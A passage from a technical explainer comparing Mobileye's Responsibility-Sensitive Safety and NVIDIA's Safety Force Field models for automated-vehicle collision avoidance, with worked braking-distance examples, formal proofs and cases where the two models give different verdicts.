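Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a duty for such cases, based on the maxim about avoiding a crash without causing another. It applies when the situation is dangerous and the other car has broken its own limits. The ego vehicle predicts that the other car will keep its present acceleration or, if it is slowing down, brake to a stop and stay there. The ego vehicle then looks for a manoeuvre that would avoid a collision under this prediction and end in a safe situation. If such a manoeuvre exists and is legal, the ego vehicle must carry one out.

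A manoeuvre is legal if it begins within the limits that the ego vehicle must observe toward everyone else. This condition is meant to prevent one evasion from causing another crash, and it keeps the earlier proof valid. The ego vehicle may brake as hard as *B*, but its sideways acceleration must stay below the ordinary limit throughout.

The duty helps a great deal when the front car brakes harder than its limit, because the rear car must then brake harder too if that would avoid a crash. In the example with braking at 10 m/s², the rear car would stop with about 3 m to spare if it braked at 4.5 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² after its response time, so it must do so.

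The duty is less effective against the drifting neighbour. The neighbour may use its own response time before it has to correct, so it breaks no limit for the first half second, and the ego vehicle has no duty to evade until then. The cars are then about 0.76 s from contact. In that time, braking at 8 m/s² would move the ego vehicle back 2.3 m relative to its neighbour, less than a car's length. Accelerating away sideways at 0.2 m/s², the limit Intel suggests, would gain 6 cm. That limit is also lower than the 0.8 m/s² at which a drifting car must brake sideways, so a car correcting its own drift could have no legal manoeuvre. Mobileye's example of swerving into a clear lane requires a much higher limit for emergencies. RSS allows a planner to evade earlier but does not require it.

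Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left this maxim out of their analysis because they considered it too vague to formalise. The definition above is fairly precise about what counts as an evasive manoeuvre, but it doesn't specify how far ahead the ego vehicle must plan or which manoeuvre to choose when several would work.

### Formal proofs of RSS

Mobileye's proofs are mathematical arguments written on paper. Other researchers have since tried to state them more exactly and to have a computer check parts of them.

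Hasuo treats an RSS rule as a condition that a checker can test now, paired with a proper response that avoids collisions if it starts while the condition is true. He proves that the rule for one lane has this property. He also proves that, for any list of such rules, a vehicle never collides if at every moment at least one condition is true or the vehicle is carrying out a response that it began while the matching condition was true.

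These proofs assume that other vehicles act responsibly. Hasuo therefore adds a second requirement that the proper response itself be responsible, so that other vehicles can assume the same of the ego vehicle. He can argue only informally that the proper response meets this requirement, because the five maxims of RSS are not mathematical statements.

In 2022, Hasuo identified three gaps in RSS. No list of rules covered every driving scenario, the existing proofs were not machine-checked, and the rules assumed that measured positions and speeds were correct, although sensors make errors. He regards the incomplete list as less serious for a checker than for a full proof of safety. A checker can enforce the rules it has without intervening in other situations, although the vehicle has no safety guarantee in those situations.

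Strauss and Mitsch produced machine-checked proofs for longitudinal driving with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. In their model, a controller repeatedly checks the gap. If the gap is safe, each car may choose any acceleration within its limits and keep it for up to ρ seconds. Otherwise, the proper response applies. Their proof for two cars travelling the same way relies on the fact that, after every cycle, the rear car's stopping point under minimum braking still lies behind the front car's stopping point under maximum braking. They proved a similar statement for oncoming cars, but in their version both cars brake equally hard.

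They also showed that the RSS safe distance is no longer than necessary, both for cars travelling the same way and for oncoming cars. If the starting gap is any shorter, some permitted sequence of actions ends in a collision.

The lateral case remained unproved. A car must stop before it switches from driving forwards to reversing, but its sideways movement can change direction without a stop, so the longitudinal proofs don't apply directly. Each longitudinal proof also assumes an initial gap that is safe under its own formula, so neither covers the jump in safe distance when a stationary car starts to reverse. The motion model in both proofs leaves out tyre friction, and including it would make the equations harder to solve.

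The printed formula for the safe distance omits ρ² from the acceleration term. The theorem would be false with that formula for response times ρ above one second, so the omission is presumably a misprint that wasn't in the version the prover checked. Anyone building a checker from the paper would still have to notice it.

The two researchers then translated a verified controller into Python in a way that preserves the proof, apart from rounding errors, and generated a monitor from the same model. They tested the monitor in simulation on a deliberately faulty controller, which kept accelerating for one step after it should have begun the proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the collision that followed.

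Hasuo's group developed an extension, goal-aware RSS, to address the shortage of rules for complex manoeuvres. It adds a proof that the vehicle reaches its goal to the proof that it avoids collisions. In the standard example, a car has to cross to the side of the road and stop at a chosen place. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes the original RSS rules as necessary but not enough for this, since a car can avoid every collision without ever reaching that place.

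*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains dFHL, the logic behind the extension. dFHL adds equations of motion to Floyd–Hoare logic, a standard method for proving that computer programs are correct. Each statement in dFHL has four parts: a condition that is true at the start, a driving manoeuvre, a goal that is true at the end, and a safety condition that is true throughout. To derive a rule for pulling over, the group divides the task into steps, such as changing to lane 2 and then to lane 3, and works backwards. It first calculates what must be true before the last step for that step to succeed. This requirement becomes part of the goal of the previous step. Repeating the process back to the first step gives a condition that the vehicle can check before it begins.

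The approach makes long manoeuvres manageable, but each one still needs its own proof. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) calls for separate proofs for many scenarios if RSS is to be applied broadly.

### Does RSS prevent harm or assign blame?

The sources give some support to the common objection that RSS protects the manufacturer from blame instead of people from harm. Two definitions in the Mobileye paper still call the start of a dangerous situation the "blame time". Hasuo lists deciding liability for crashes among the first uses of RSS, and notes that a clear limit on their responsibility would help companies for which unpredictable liability is a serious commercial risk.

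Mobileye says the rules exist to prevent crashes. *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) explains the duty to evade with the words "because ultimately, the goal is to prevent collisions". It begins with a driver who has right of way at a junction but keeps a foot over the brake, and so avoids both a car that fails to yield and a pedestrian hidden by a parked van. Mobileye also claims that an automated vehicle following the five rules will never cause an accident, and invites outsiders to look for situations that such a vehicle could not handle.

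The objection is wrong about much of the model, because the safe distance and the proper response take effect before a crash and prevent the ego vehicle from hitting the car ahead, whether or not anyone later assigns fault. The duty to evade applies specifically when another road user is to blame.

But responsibility also determines how cautiously the vehicle drives before anything has gone wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches the crossing on green. The car has priority, so it can drive at normal speed without allowing for the pedestrian stepping out. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop under the proper response, the car is not responsible for hitting them.

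At 50 km/h with the base-case parameters, "too close" means within about 35 m. If the pedestrian steps out between 19 m and 35 m ahead, the car can still stop by braking at 8 m/s² after half a second, and the duty to evade requires it to. Within 19 m, it can't stop in time. A car that had already slowed to 30 km/h could stop in 8.5 m, but RSS doesn't require it to slow down, because the car may assume that the pedestrian will wait. The same rules would require a slower approach if the pedestrian had priority, so the protection depends on whose mistakes the car must allow for.

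## How the Safety Force Field judges an action

SFF uses a single test for following a car, meeting oncoming cars and keeping a gap to the side, whereas RSS has a separate formula for each. The test is based on the safety procedure each road user would use to stop.

Nistér and colleagues explain the model in their introduction, mostly with diagrams. The same four engineers give more of the equations in an NVIDIA patent application, *Safety Procedure Analysis for Obstacle Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nister, Lee and colleagues, 2019). The definitions and proof here are based on those two documents. NVIDIA's full mathematical treatment is in a separate paper, *The Safety Force Field*.

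### A car facing a wall

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s towards a wall, and its safety procedure is to brake at 5 m/s² or harder until it stops. At 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 m and three seconds to stop. If the wall is 60 m away, SFF places no limit on the car for the next 37.5 m. Once the wall is 22.5 m away, the car must brake.

Nistér and colleagues draw such cases with space along the horizontal axis and time up the vertical axis. The wall appears as a vertical strip because it stays in the same place. The braking car appears as a strip that curves upwards and becomes vertical where the car stops. As long as the strips don't touch, the car can still stop in time. The same drawing works for a reversing car.

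SFF only sets the point after which the car must brake. A car that always waited until then would be uncomfortable to ride in, and NVIDIA leaves comfort to the planner.

The safety procedure sets the minimum braking, so the car may brake harder. SFF therefore needs a second schedule for the hardest possible braking, which matters to anyone driving behind. The two schedules play the same roles as minimum and maximum braking in RSS. In NVIDIA's version, the braking builds up over time, but constant rates make the arithmetic easier to follow.

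The claimed set is every point in space and time that the car might occupy while braking between the two schedules. The table shows this set for a 5 m long car travelling at 15 m/s, with minimum braking of 5 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s². Distances are measured forward from the front bumper's current position.

| Time from now | Rear bumper at maximum braking | Front bumper at minimum braking | Length of road claimed |
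|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −5.0 m | 0.0 m | 5.0 m |
| 1 s | 6.0 m | 12.5 m | 6.5 m |
| 2 s | 9.1 m | 20.0 m | 10.9 m |
| 3 s and later | 9.1 m | 22.5 m | 13.4 m |

The claim covers particular places at particular times. For example, others can use the first 6 m of road one second from now, because the car will have left that stretch by then even if it brakes as hard as it can.

### Two moving cars

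When the obstacle is another car, SFF requires action when the two claimed sets are about to overlap. Suppose two cars are driving towards each other at 15 m/s and 10 m/s, each with minimum braking of 5 m/s². The first needs 22.5 m to stop and the second needs 10 m, so their claimed sets touch when the cars are 32.5 m apart. Until then, neither has to act. At 32.5 m both must brake, and if both brake at exactly 5 m/s², they stop with their front bumpers touching.

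Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 m/s. The follower's minimum braking is 4 m/s², which stops it in 112.5 m. The lead car's maximum braking is 8 m/s², which stops it in 56.25 m. The claimed sets touch when the gap equals the difference between these stopping distances, which is also 56.25 m. They touch at a point 7.5 seconds in the future, when the follower would come to rest against a lead car that had been stationary for 3.75 seconds.

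The follower must act at this moment, because if it waits and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower will hit it. The lead car's only duty is not to brake harder than its maximum. Nistér and colleagues appeal to common sense here, since it would be unreasonable to forbid a driver to brake whenever another car is close behind.

The RSS formula gives 56.25 m with a response time of zero and 79.1 m in the base case, where the response time is half a second.

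Nistér and colleagues deliberately leave out the delay because they want a standard to specify when a car starts to brake, which others can observe from outside. A manufacturer with a slow computer must then make it decide earlier. In the patent application by Nistér and colleagues, the checker does this by calculating every state that another road user could reach during the delay and testing the ego vehicle against all of them. It needs only one predicted state for the ego vehicle, because it has a record of the commands already sent to the steering and brakes.

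### Adding steering

Real cars have width and can steer, so the plot needs a second dimension of space, and the claimed set becomes a solid shape with two dimensions of road and one of time. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Workflow*, part of its driving software documentation, describes the shape for a car that brakes in a straight line. The shape is a long rectangle when seen from above. From the side, with time on one axis, it is a parabola because the car covers less ground each second.

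The safety procedure must now include steering, and it should end sideways movement as quickly as possible. What counts as sideways depends on the place. On a motorway, the car follows the lane while braking, and if it is changing lanes, it must line up with the road. In a car park or at low speed, the car can brake in a straight line or hold the steering wheel where it is, which is the default in NVIDIA's software. An advantage of this choice is that it doesn't depend on lane detection. Nistér and colleagues note that cars usually have fewer independent ways of detecting lanes than of detecting obstacles.

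Time matters most where paths cross. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and its front bumper is 15 m from the path of a car crossing at 10 m/s. At its minimum braking of 5 m/s², the ego vehicle would reach that path after 1.27 seconds. The crossing car needs another 5 m to clear the ego vehicle's path, which takes 0.69 seconds even if it brakes at 8 m/s². The two claimed sets cover some of the same road but at different times, so they don't overlap and SFF requires nothing.

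The result changes if the crossing car needs another 8 m to clear the ego vehicle's path. At maximum braking, the crossing car would stop after 6.25 m, still in that path. The claimed sets overlap, and the ego vehicle, which needs 22.5 m to stop, should already have been braking.

Other road users have their own safety procedures. For an inattentive pedestrian, Nistér and colleagues allow the "safety procedure" to be running in any direction as fast as the person can. The claimed set then spreads in all directions, so the ego vehicle has to behave cautiously. The calculation assumes only a maximum running speed.

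### Measuring the overlap

A checker must also measure whether an action makes an overlap better or worse. SFF does this with the safety potential, a number ρ for each pair of road users. ρ must be positive when their claimed sets overlap and zero when they don't, apart from a thin margin around the overlap, and it must never rise while both carry out their safety procedures. SFF allows any formula that meets these conditions.

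One choice of potential in the introduction is the sum of two times, one for each car. The checker simulates both safety procedures, finds when the cars would first touch, and calculates how much longer each would have kept moving if the other had not been there. The table gives this sum for the oncoming cars at 15 m/s and 10 m/s, counting zero for a car that has already stopped.

| Gap when both start braking at 5 m/s² | First contact | Safety potential | Closing speed at contact |
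|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5 m | as the faster car stops | 0 s | 0 m/s |
| 30 m | after 2.00 s | 1.00 s | 5.0 m/s |
| 25 m | after 1.38 s | 2.24 s | 11.2 m/s |
| 20 m | after 1.00 s | 3.00 s | 15.0 m/s |

With constant braking at the same rate, the potential is proportional to the closing speed, so a higher value means a harder impact. Nistér and colleagues give this as their reason for the choice. With other braking schedules, the potential still increases with the closing speed, but not proportionally.

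Another option in the patent application is to measure the volume of the overlap. This method covers each claimed set with a smooth function, multiplies the two functions, and adds up the product over space and time until both road users have stopped.

Different formulas for the safety potential give different numbers for the same situation. *Safety Potential (SP)*, an entry in an online catalogue of measures of traffic danger, classes the scale as ordinal: the values rank situations, but a value of 2 doesn't mean twice the danger of a value of 1. The entry lists no target values, and SFF doesn't need any because it only compares the effects of different actions on the same potential.

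### The single rule

The potential depends on what both road users do, but the ego vehicle controls only its own movement. NVIDIA separates the two with the chain rule from calculus. Let x₁ be the state of the ego vehicle, meaning its position, heading and speed, and x₂ the state of the other road user. The potential then changes over time at the rate

dρ/dt = (∂ρ/∂x₁)·(dx₁/dt) + (∂ρ/∂x₂)·(dx₂/dt)

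The first term is the ego vehicle's contribution and the second is the other road user's. Each term combines how sensitive the potential is to a road user's state with how that state is changing. The model takes its name from the sensitivity to the ego vehicle's state, ∂ρ/∂x₁, because its negative points in the direction that lowers the potential fastest, like a force pushing the ego vehicle away from the overlap.

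The case of one car following another shows how the split works. A simple potential for it is the number of metres by which the follower's stopping point lies beyond the lead car's. With speeds v₁ and v₂, minimum braking *b* for the follower, maximum braking *B* for the lead car and a gap g between them, this is

ρ = v₁²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B) − g

whenever the result is positive, and zero otherwise. If the cars' accelerations are a₁ and a₂, with negative values for braking, an overlap changes at the rate

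dρ/dt = v₁(1 + a₁/b) − v₂(1 + a₂/B)

The table gives each term for two cars at 30 m/s, with *b* at 4 m/s² and *B* at 8 m/s². A positive number means the car is increasing the overlap by that many metres per second.

| Action | Follower's contribution | Lead car's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | +45 | −37.5 |
| Hold speed | +30 | −30 |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 0 | −15 |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | −30 | 0 |

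SFF's one rule is that every road user must do at least as well as its safety procedure at improving the potential. The safety procedure covers a range of braking, here from 4 to 8 m/s², and the patent application sets the standard at the least helpful action in that range. For the follower this is braking at 4 m/s², so it must brake at least that hard. For the lead car it is braking at 8 m/s², so it may brake at up to that rate, hold its speed or accelerate. If the lead car braked at 10 m/s², its contribution would be +7.5, which breaks the rule.

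In this way, SFF gives the two cars different duties without a special rule for following. For oncoming cars, both terms have the same form as the follower's, so both cars must brake.

If both cars hold their speed, their contributions are +30 and −30, so the overlap doesn't change. The follower is still breaking the rule, because it relies on the lead car's motion to cancel its own contribution, and the two no longer cancel once the lead car brakes.

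### Why compliant road users never collide

The proof requires that whenever the checker recalculates the claimed set while the road user is carrying out its safety procedure, the new set lies inside the old one.

A car at 30 m/s with the same two braking limits has a claim in which it stops between 56.25 m and 112.5 m ahead. The table shows how that range changes after one second, measured from the same starting point.

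| Braking during the second | Nearest stopping point | Furthest stopping point | Inside the first claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 78.0 m | 127.0 m | No, too far |
| 4 m/s² | 70.3 m | 112.5 m | Yes |
| 6 m/s² | 63.0 m | 99.0 m | Yes |
| 8 m/s² | 56.3 m | 86.5 m | Yes |
| 10 m/s² | 50.0 m | 75.0 m | No, too short |

As long as a car stays within its two schedules, its claim shrinks without covering anything new. The running pedestrian's claim behaves the same way, because every place the person can reach from a new position was already reachable from the old one.

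NVIDIA's software has an option that makes claimed sets wider further into the future, to allow for uncertain control and reaction time. The proof still holds if the extra width depends on how far ahead in time each point is. A point three seconds ahead gets a wide margin now and a narrower one a second later, when it is two seconds ahead, so the recalculated set still fits inside the old one.

If no claimed sets overlap at the start and every road user follows the rule, no road users collide. The potential starts at zero for every pair. A road user who carries out the safety procedure cannot raise it, because its claimed set doesn't grow. The rule requires everyone to do at least as well, so each road user's contribution to the potential's rate of change is zero or negative. By the chain rule, the rate of change is the sum of these contributions, so the potential cannot rise above zero and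 the claimed sets never overlap. Each claimed set includes the road user's present position, so the road users never touch.

According to Ng, this result requires all road users to comply with SFF and the ego vehicle's perception and control to stay within their design margins.

Like the RSS proof, this one assumes a safe start, so it doesn't cover an obstacle that first comes into view within the stopping distance. One release of NVIDIA's software considers only obstacles within 120 m. Two cars approaching each other, each at 30 m/s with minimum braking of 4 m/s², need 225 m between them to stop, so their claimed sets would overlap before the checker considered the other car. With minimum braking of 8 m/s², they would need only 112.5 m.

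Each road user's procedure must also stay the same. If the software switches from following the lane to braking in a straight line, or corrects its estimate of where the lane goes, the claimed set may jump onto road it didn't cover before. The proof doesn't rule out an overlap caused by such a jump.

Finally, the chain rule describes continuous time, but a computer checks at intervals. If the oncoming cars hold their speeds of 15 m/s and 10 m/s, the gap between their claims closes at 25 m/s, or 2.5 m between checks at ten checks per second. If the potential stayed at zero until the claims touched, the first warning could come after they had overlapped by up to 2.5 m.

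NVIDIA deals with this by smoothing the potential so it starts to rise just before contact. The patent application defines the smooth edge with a standard function that equals e^(−1/(1−x²)) for x between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. The smoothed layer, or some other margin, must be at least as thick as the distance the claims can advance between checks.

When another driver breaks the rule, the Safety Force Field guarantees only that the ego vehicle doesn't add to the danger, because the ego vehicle's own contribution is still never positive. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Sample*, a demonstration program, assumes in its check that every road user carries out its safety procedure, but it corrects only the ego vehicle's controls.

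The separate contributions can also help settle who caused a crash. Nister and colleagues look at the unbroken period before the collision when the potential was above zero. A road user who raised the potential during that period is at fault, provided the other was behaving reasonably, for example not driving far above the speed limit. If two cars are approaching each other and one brakes at 5 m/s² while the other continues at 10 m/s, their contributions are 0 and +10, so the second is at fault.

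The guarantee applies only if the claimed sets come from real safety procedures. In *Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator*, Suk, Kim and colleagues (2022) rebuilt SFF for an open-source driving simulator because NVIDIA doesn't publish its code. They wanted to use the safety potential to design a driving policy, but found that they first needed a safety procedure to calculate the potential. So they trained a neural network to predict each vehicle's accelerations from the vehicles' states and a map, and built the claimed sets from its output. Their potential measures the area where two of these sets overlap. NVIDIA's proof doesn't apply to their version because nothing ensures that a predicted set will shrink as the vehicle brakes.

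### The control constraint image

A driver's two main choices at any moment are how much to steer and how much to brake or accelerate. SFF can therefore show its results as a two-dimensional map, which Nistér and colleagues call the control constraint image. The horizontal axis is steering, from left to right, and the vertical axis is acceleration, with hard braking at the bottom. The checker colours each point according to whether that combination does at least as well as the safety procedure. NVIDIA's *Control Constraints Data*, which documents the same limits in its software, expresses them as a front-wheel angle in radians and an acceleration in metres per second squared.

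Each predicted collision adds one constraint to the map. In the patent application's motion model, the ego vehicle's contribution is the sum of a fixed part, a part proportional to steering and a part proportional to acceleration, so the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions is roughly a straight line. A car directly ahead gives a horizontal line at the minimum braking rate, and everything above it is forbidden. A car alongside gives a steep line, because steering matters more than speed. With several cars around the ego vehicle, an action must be on the permitted side of every line.

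Nistér and colleagues describe a car that cuts in from the right, just ahead of the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle may brake and steer left, but it may not accelerate or steer right. The car cutting in may steer back to the right or accelerate away, so it doesn't have to brake. If a third car is close on the ego vehicle's left, the ego vehicle can only brake hard and follow the lane.

Where two cars' paths cross, the constraints can change from moment to moment. At first, one car may have to brake while the other only has to avoid steering towards it. If neither gives way, both soon have to brake hard.

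The safety procedure is always permitted, however many constraints apply. Each constraint requires the ego vehicle to do at least as well as the least helpful action in its safety procedure, and every action in the procedure meets that standard by definition. The procedure is the same whichever road user the checker is considering, so it satisfies all the constraints at once. It is therefore always available as a fallback when a planner proposes a forbidden action, though SFF normally looks for a permitted action closer to the proposal.

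A permitted action may not prevent a collision. If a load falls off a lorry and lands 80 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² would stop the vehicle in 56.25 m. But the rule requires only the minimum braking of 4 m/s², at which the vehicle would hit the load at 16 m/s (58 km/h). The rule permits both actions. RSS's duty to evade would require the harder braking if it would avoid the collision without endangering anyone else. Nistér and colleagues are wary of relying on evasive manoeuvres beyond the safety procedure, because they are not guaranteed to work and may interfere with other road users. The patent application does allow a change to the safety procedure to reduce harm when a collision is likely or unavoidable.

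Setting the minimum braking higher would help in this case, but it would also let the ego vehicle follow other cars more closely. With a minimum of 7 m/s², it would stop in 64.3 m and avoid the load. The gap at which it must start braking behind another car at 30 m/s would fall from 56.25 m to 8 m, before any allowance for delay.

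## Where the two models give different verdicts

RSS and SFF agree on the simplest cases. Both require the rear car to keep its distance from the car in front, and two oncoming cars to brake. They differ when a car moves from one lane or road into another. RSS then assigns duties according to which gap became unsafe last and who has priority, while SFF checks only whether the claimed sets overlap. The examples below use the same braking values for both models, a minimum of 4 m/s² and a maximum of 8 m/s².

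### A close cut-in

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s in the left lane. A car 20 m ahead in the right lane, travelling at the same speed, starts to drift left at 0.5 m/s. The longitudinal gap is below the RSS safe distance of 79.1 m, so only the lateral gap keeps the situation safe. When the lateral gap falls below 0.63 m, RSS requires the other driver to stop drifting. The ego vehicle must not move right, but it doesn't have to brake.

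Under SFF, both drivers must act once their claimed sets overlap. The ego vehicle must brake or steer left, and the other driver must steer back or accelerate away.

The table shows when each duty begins as the lateral gap closes. The SFF figures don't allow for delay, and the figure for lining up with the lane uses the lateral braking of 0.8 m/s² that Intel suggests for RSS.

| Lateral gap | Model | Duty |
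|---|---|---|
| 1.54 m | SFF, if the safety procedure is to brake in a straight line | Both drivers must act |
| 0.63 m | RSS | The other driver's response time begins |
| 0.38 m | RSS | The other driver must brake sideways, and if this doesn't happen the ego vehicle must evade |
| 0.16 m | SFF, if the safety procedure is to line up with the lane | Both drivers must act |

The choice of safety procedure therefore matters more here than the choice of model. Cars in neighbouring lanes are often about 1.5 m apart, so with the straight-line procedure the ego vehicle would brake for almost any neighbouring car that drifted at this speed. With the lane-following procedure, it would get almost no warning unless the implementer added a margin.

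If the other driver completes the cut-in, the ego vehicle is 20 m behind a car at 30 m/s. SFF treats this as ordinary following and requires braking at 4 m/s² for 1.2 seconds, which slows the ego vehicle to 25.2 m/s. The ordinary RSS rule for following doesn't apply, because the lateral gap became unsafe after the longitudinal gap did. The ego vehicle has to drop back only because of the duty to evade, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed partly to keep cars from remaining in a dangerous situation. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes 1.8 seconds, longer than under SFF because the RSS distance includes the response time. RSS also allows gentler braking if it restores a safe gap within the planning period.

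RSS requires harder braking than SFF if the driver who cut in then brakes at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle immediately brakes at SFF's minimum of 4 m/s², it hits the other car at a closing speed of 12.6 m/s. It can stop with 5 m to spare by braking at 8 m/s² after half a second, so RSS's duty to evade requires it to brake hard enough to avoid the crash.

An RSS checker has to store whether the longitudinal or lateral gap became unsafe last, because that determines which rule applies. If it loses track of a car that has cut in and detects it again a moment later, it can't recover that information from the current positions and speeds. An SFF checker's verdict doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

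### Pushing into a congested lane

In a slow queue, drivers often change lane by edging the front of the car into a small opening and waiting for the driver behind to let them in. Nistér and colleagues claim that a model cannot allow this if it requires at least one of the longitudinal and lateral distances to be safe. The car changing lane has to enter the other driver's path before it is fully ahead, so for a while neither distance is safe. Ng likewise argues in *Eliminating Collisions with Safety Force Field* that many such manoeuvres are safe even though the car is not clear in either direction.

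The claim is correct for parallel lanes. Suppose both cars are moving forward at 2 m/s and the ego vehicle is also moving left at 0.5 m/s. RSS requires the ego vehicle's rear bumper to be 2.1 m ahead of the other car's front bumper before the lateral gap falls below 0.63 m. If it isn't, the ego vehicle must start braking sideways within half a second and then may not move any closer. RSS sets these distances so that the ego vehicle stops moving sideways before it enters the other car's path. A 5 m long ego vehicle also needs 2.1 m to the car in front, so the opening must be more than 9 m long.

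SFF can allow a much tighter manoeuvre. A car at 2 m/s stops in half a metre, so the claimed sets extend only a little beyond the cars. The ego vehicle may put its front corner into the lane as long as the other driver still has room to stop. If the other driver keeps coming and the claimed sets are about to overlap, both vehicles must act, and the ego vehicle may not push further in.

But the claim doesn't apply to all of RSS, because the Mobileye paper uses different definitions for merges, where two routes of different shape join. The car closer to the shared stretch of road counts as in front, and the distance is safe if the other car can stop behind it. A car without priority may therefore merge if the driver on the main route has time to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this crucial in dense traffic.

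RSS has a separate rule for places without lanes, such as car parks. The distance between two cars is safe if they would not collide on any pair of paths they could follow while braking. This rule is very close to SFF's test for overlapping claimed sets, and it doesn't treat longitudinal and lateral gaps separately.

Mobileye intended RSS to allow lane changes in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to slow down, because an automated vehicle that obeyed it would block traffic. Their rule for parallel lanes lets the ego vehicle make the driver behind brake, but only after it has a safe longitudinal gap. In a queue with short gaps, a car whose planner is checked by RSS may have to wait until another driver deliberately makes room.

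### Junctions and right of way

The ordinary RSS formulas fail at a junction. To a driver on the main road, a car approaching on a side road at 10 m/s appears to be moving sideways at that speed. Under the limits meant for lane drift, the lateral gap would already count as unsafe when the car was 69 m away, so traffic on the main road would have to slow down for cars that were about to stop anyway.

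Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore define positions along each car's own route and specify which route has priority. The longitudinal distance is safe in any of three cases:

- The car without priority can still stop before entering the other route.
- One car is ahead of the other, and the car behind can stop in time.
- The cars cannot reach the same point at the same time.

If the distance becomes unsafe, which cars must brake depends on the case that applied just before. In the first case, only the car without priority must brake, and the other may drive normally. In the second, the car behind must brake. In the third, both cars must brake.

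SFF leaves right of way to a separate layer above it and requires everyone to act when a collision threatens.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s on the main road, 35 m from the path of a car coming out of a side road. The other car travels at 10 m/s and never slows down. The table starts when the other car is 20.4 m from the ego vehicle's path, which is its RSS stopping distance including the response time.

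| Time | Distance of other car from ego vehicle's path | RSS | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 20.4 m | Other driver's response time begins; ego vehicle may drive normally | No constraint |
| 0.5 s | 15.4 m | Other driver must brake; ego vehicle must evade if the driver does not | No constraint |
| 0.8 s | 12.5 m | Same duties as before | Both must brake |

Both models require the ego vehicle to respond to a driver who fails to yield. RSS requires the response slightly earlier here because the SFF figures again include no delay.

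RSS and SFF can disagree about a driver who brakes late but stops in time. If the other car is 11 m away at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², it will stop 1 m short of the ego vehicle's path. SFF assumes the car will brake at only 4 m/s², so its claimed set still extends into that path. Under SFF, an ego vehicle close to the junction must therefore brake until the other car has slowed to 6.3 m/s. RSS uses the other car's actual braking to predict its movement when determining whether the ego vehicle has a duty to evade, so an ego vehicle with priority may continue.

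Priority tells drivers what they may expect of each other and lets traffic on the main road keep moving. But a checker that uses priority can give the wrong verdict if it misreads a traffic light or a sign. Nistér and colleagues compare SFF to an emergency braking system, which should not depend on recognising traffic lights or having a correct map. They want to validate collision avoidance separately from the long list of local traffic rules.

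The drawback is that SFF doesn't enforce those rules. Nistér and colleagues acknowledge that a car can enter a junction, stop there and block the crossing traffic without breaking any SFF constraint. SFF would also permit a proposal to drive through a red light if no claimed sets overlapped. The layer above has to reject such proposals, so a mistake in that layer can still cause the ego vehicle not to yield.

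That layer uses SFF to define yielding. A car yields if it never places a constraint on the driver with priority and leaves enough room to make this obvious. Nistér and colleagues admit that this definition is less precise than their rule for avoiding collisions. For example, a car may turn into a main road with plenty of room and then get stuck behind a stationary vehicle. Drivers behind the car will eventually have to brake, and at some point this becomes their responsibility.

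Mobileye and NVIDIA both use the phrase "right of way is given, not taken". In RSS, a green light gives a car priority, but the car must still brake for someone stuck in the junction if it has room to do so. NVIDIA uses the phrase to mean that priority never excuses a driver from an SFF constraint.

### Where response time enters

For one car following another at 30 m/s, the RSS distance is 79.1 m and the SFF distance is 56.25 m. The 22.9 m difference is the RSS allowance for delay. For oncoming cars at the same speed, both braking at 4 m/s², the difference doubles because RSS allows both drivers time to respond.

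SFF lets the implementer choose the delay. Nister and colleagues describe a version that starts its calculation from the current time plus an estimated latency, which can be fixed or come from the vehicle's own history. The table compares the gaps for different delays. The SFF column assumes that the ego vehicle holds its speed during the delay and that the front car may brake at 8 m/s² throughout.

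| Delay | RSS safe distance | SFF, gap when braking must take effect | SFF, gap when the computer must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 60.8 m | 56.25 m | 59.25 m |
| 0.5 s | 79.1 m | 56.25 m | 71.25 m |
| 1.0 s | 102.75 m | 56.25 m | 86.25 m |

The third column gives the gap if the front car has not yet braked. If it has already braked, its stopping distance is shorter, so the ego vehicle's braking must take effect at a larger gap.

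Even with the delay included, the SFF distance is shorter than the RSS distance. RSS also allows for the rear car accelerating during its response time. SFF doesn't need this allowance because it has a record of the ego vehicle's commands.

Because RSS includes the response time in its formula, a regulator can set that time and an engineer can see how much distance it adds. The SFF rule is easier to check from outside the vehicle, but if a manufacturer underestimates the response time, nothing in the basic SFF rule will reveal the mistake until the car brakes too late.

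The basic SFF rule also doesn't account for other drivers' response times. An oncoming driver who only notices the danger when the claimed sets touch will respond too late. NVIDIA lets implementers enlarge the claimed sets to cover such delays, but they have to choose the extra width themselves.

### Computing cost and openness

An RSS check needs only a few arithmetic operations for each pair of vehicles on a straight road. Ng acknowledges that SFF's overlap test takes more computing power than checking the two directions separately, and NVIDIA uses a graphics processor to speed up the test.

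The workload is still limited, because SFF also compares the ego vehicle with one road user at a time. NVIDIA's programming reference, *Safety Force Field Interface*, specifies a maximum of 150 road users, with positions for each at 16 moments, and lists the graphics processor as optional. The extra computation is therefore probably a small problem for a vehicle that already runs a large neural network, though it could matter in a cheap driver-assistance system.

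RSS has a clearer advantage in openness. Its formulas are public, and anyone can read the C++ source code of Intel's library. NVIDIA publishes the inputs, outputs and settings of its SFF software but not the code, so outsiders can't check whether the program matches the proof. Both models have legal restrictions, however. Mobileye says it has obtained intellectual property rights to protect RSS, and NVIDIA has applied for a patent on SFF.

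### The dispute over originality

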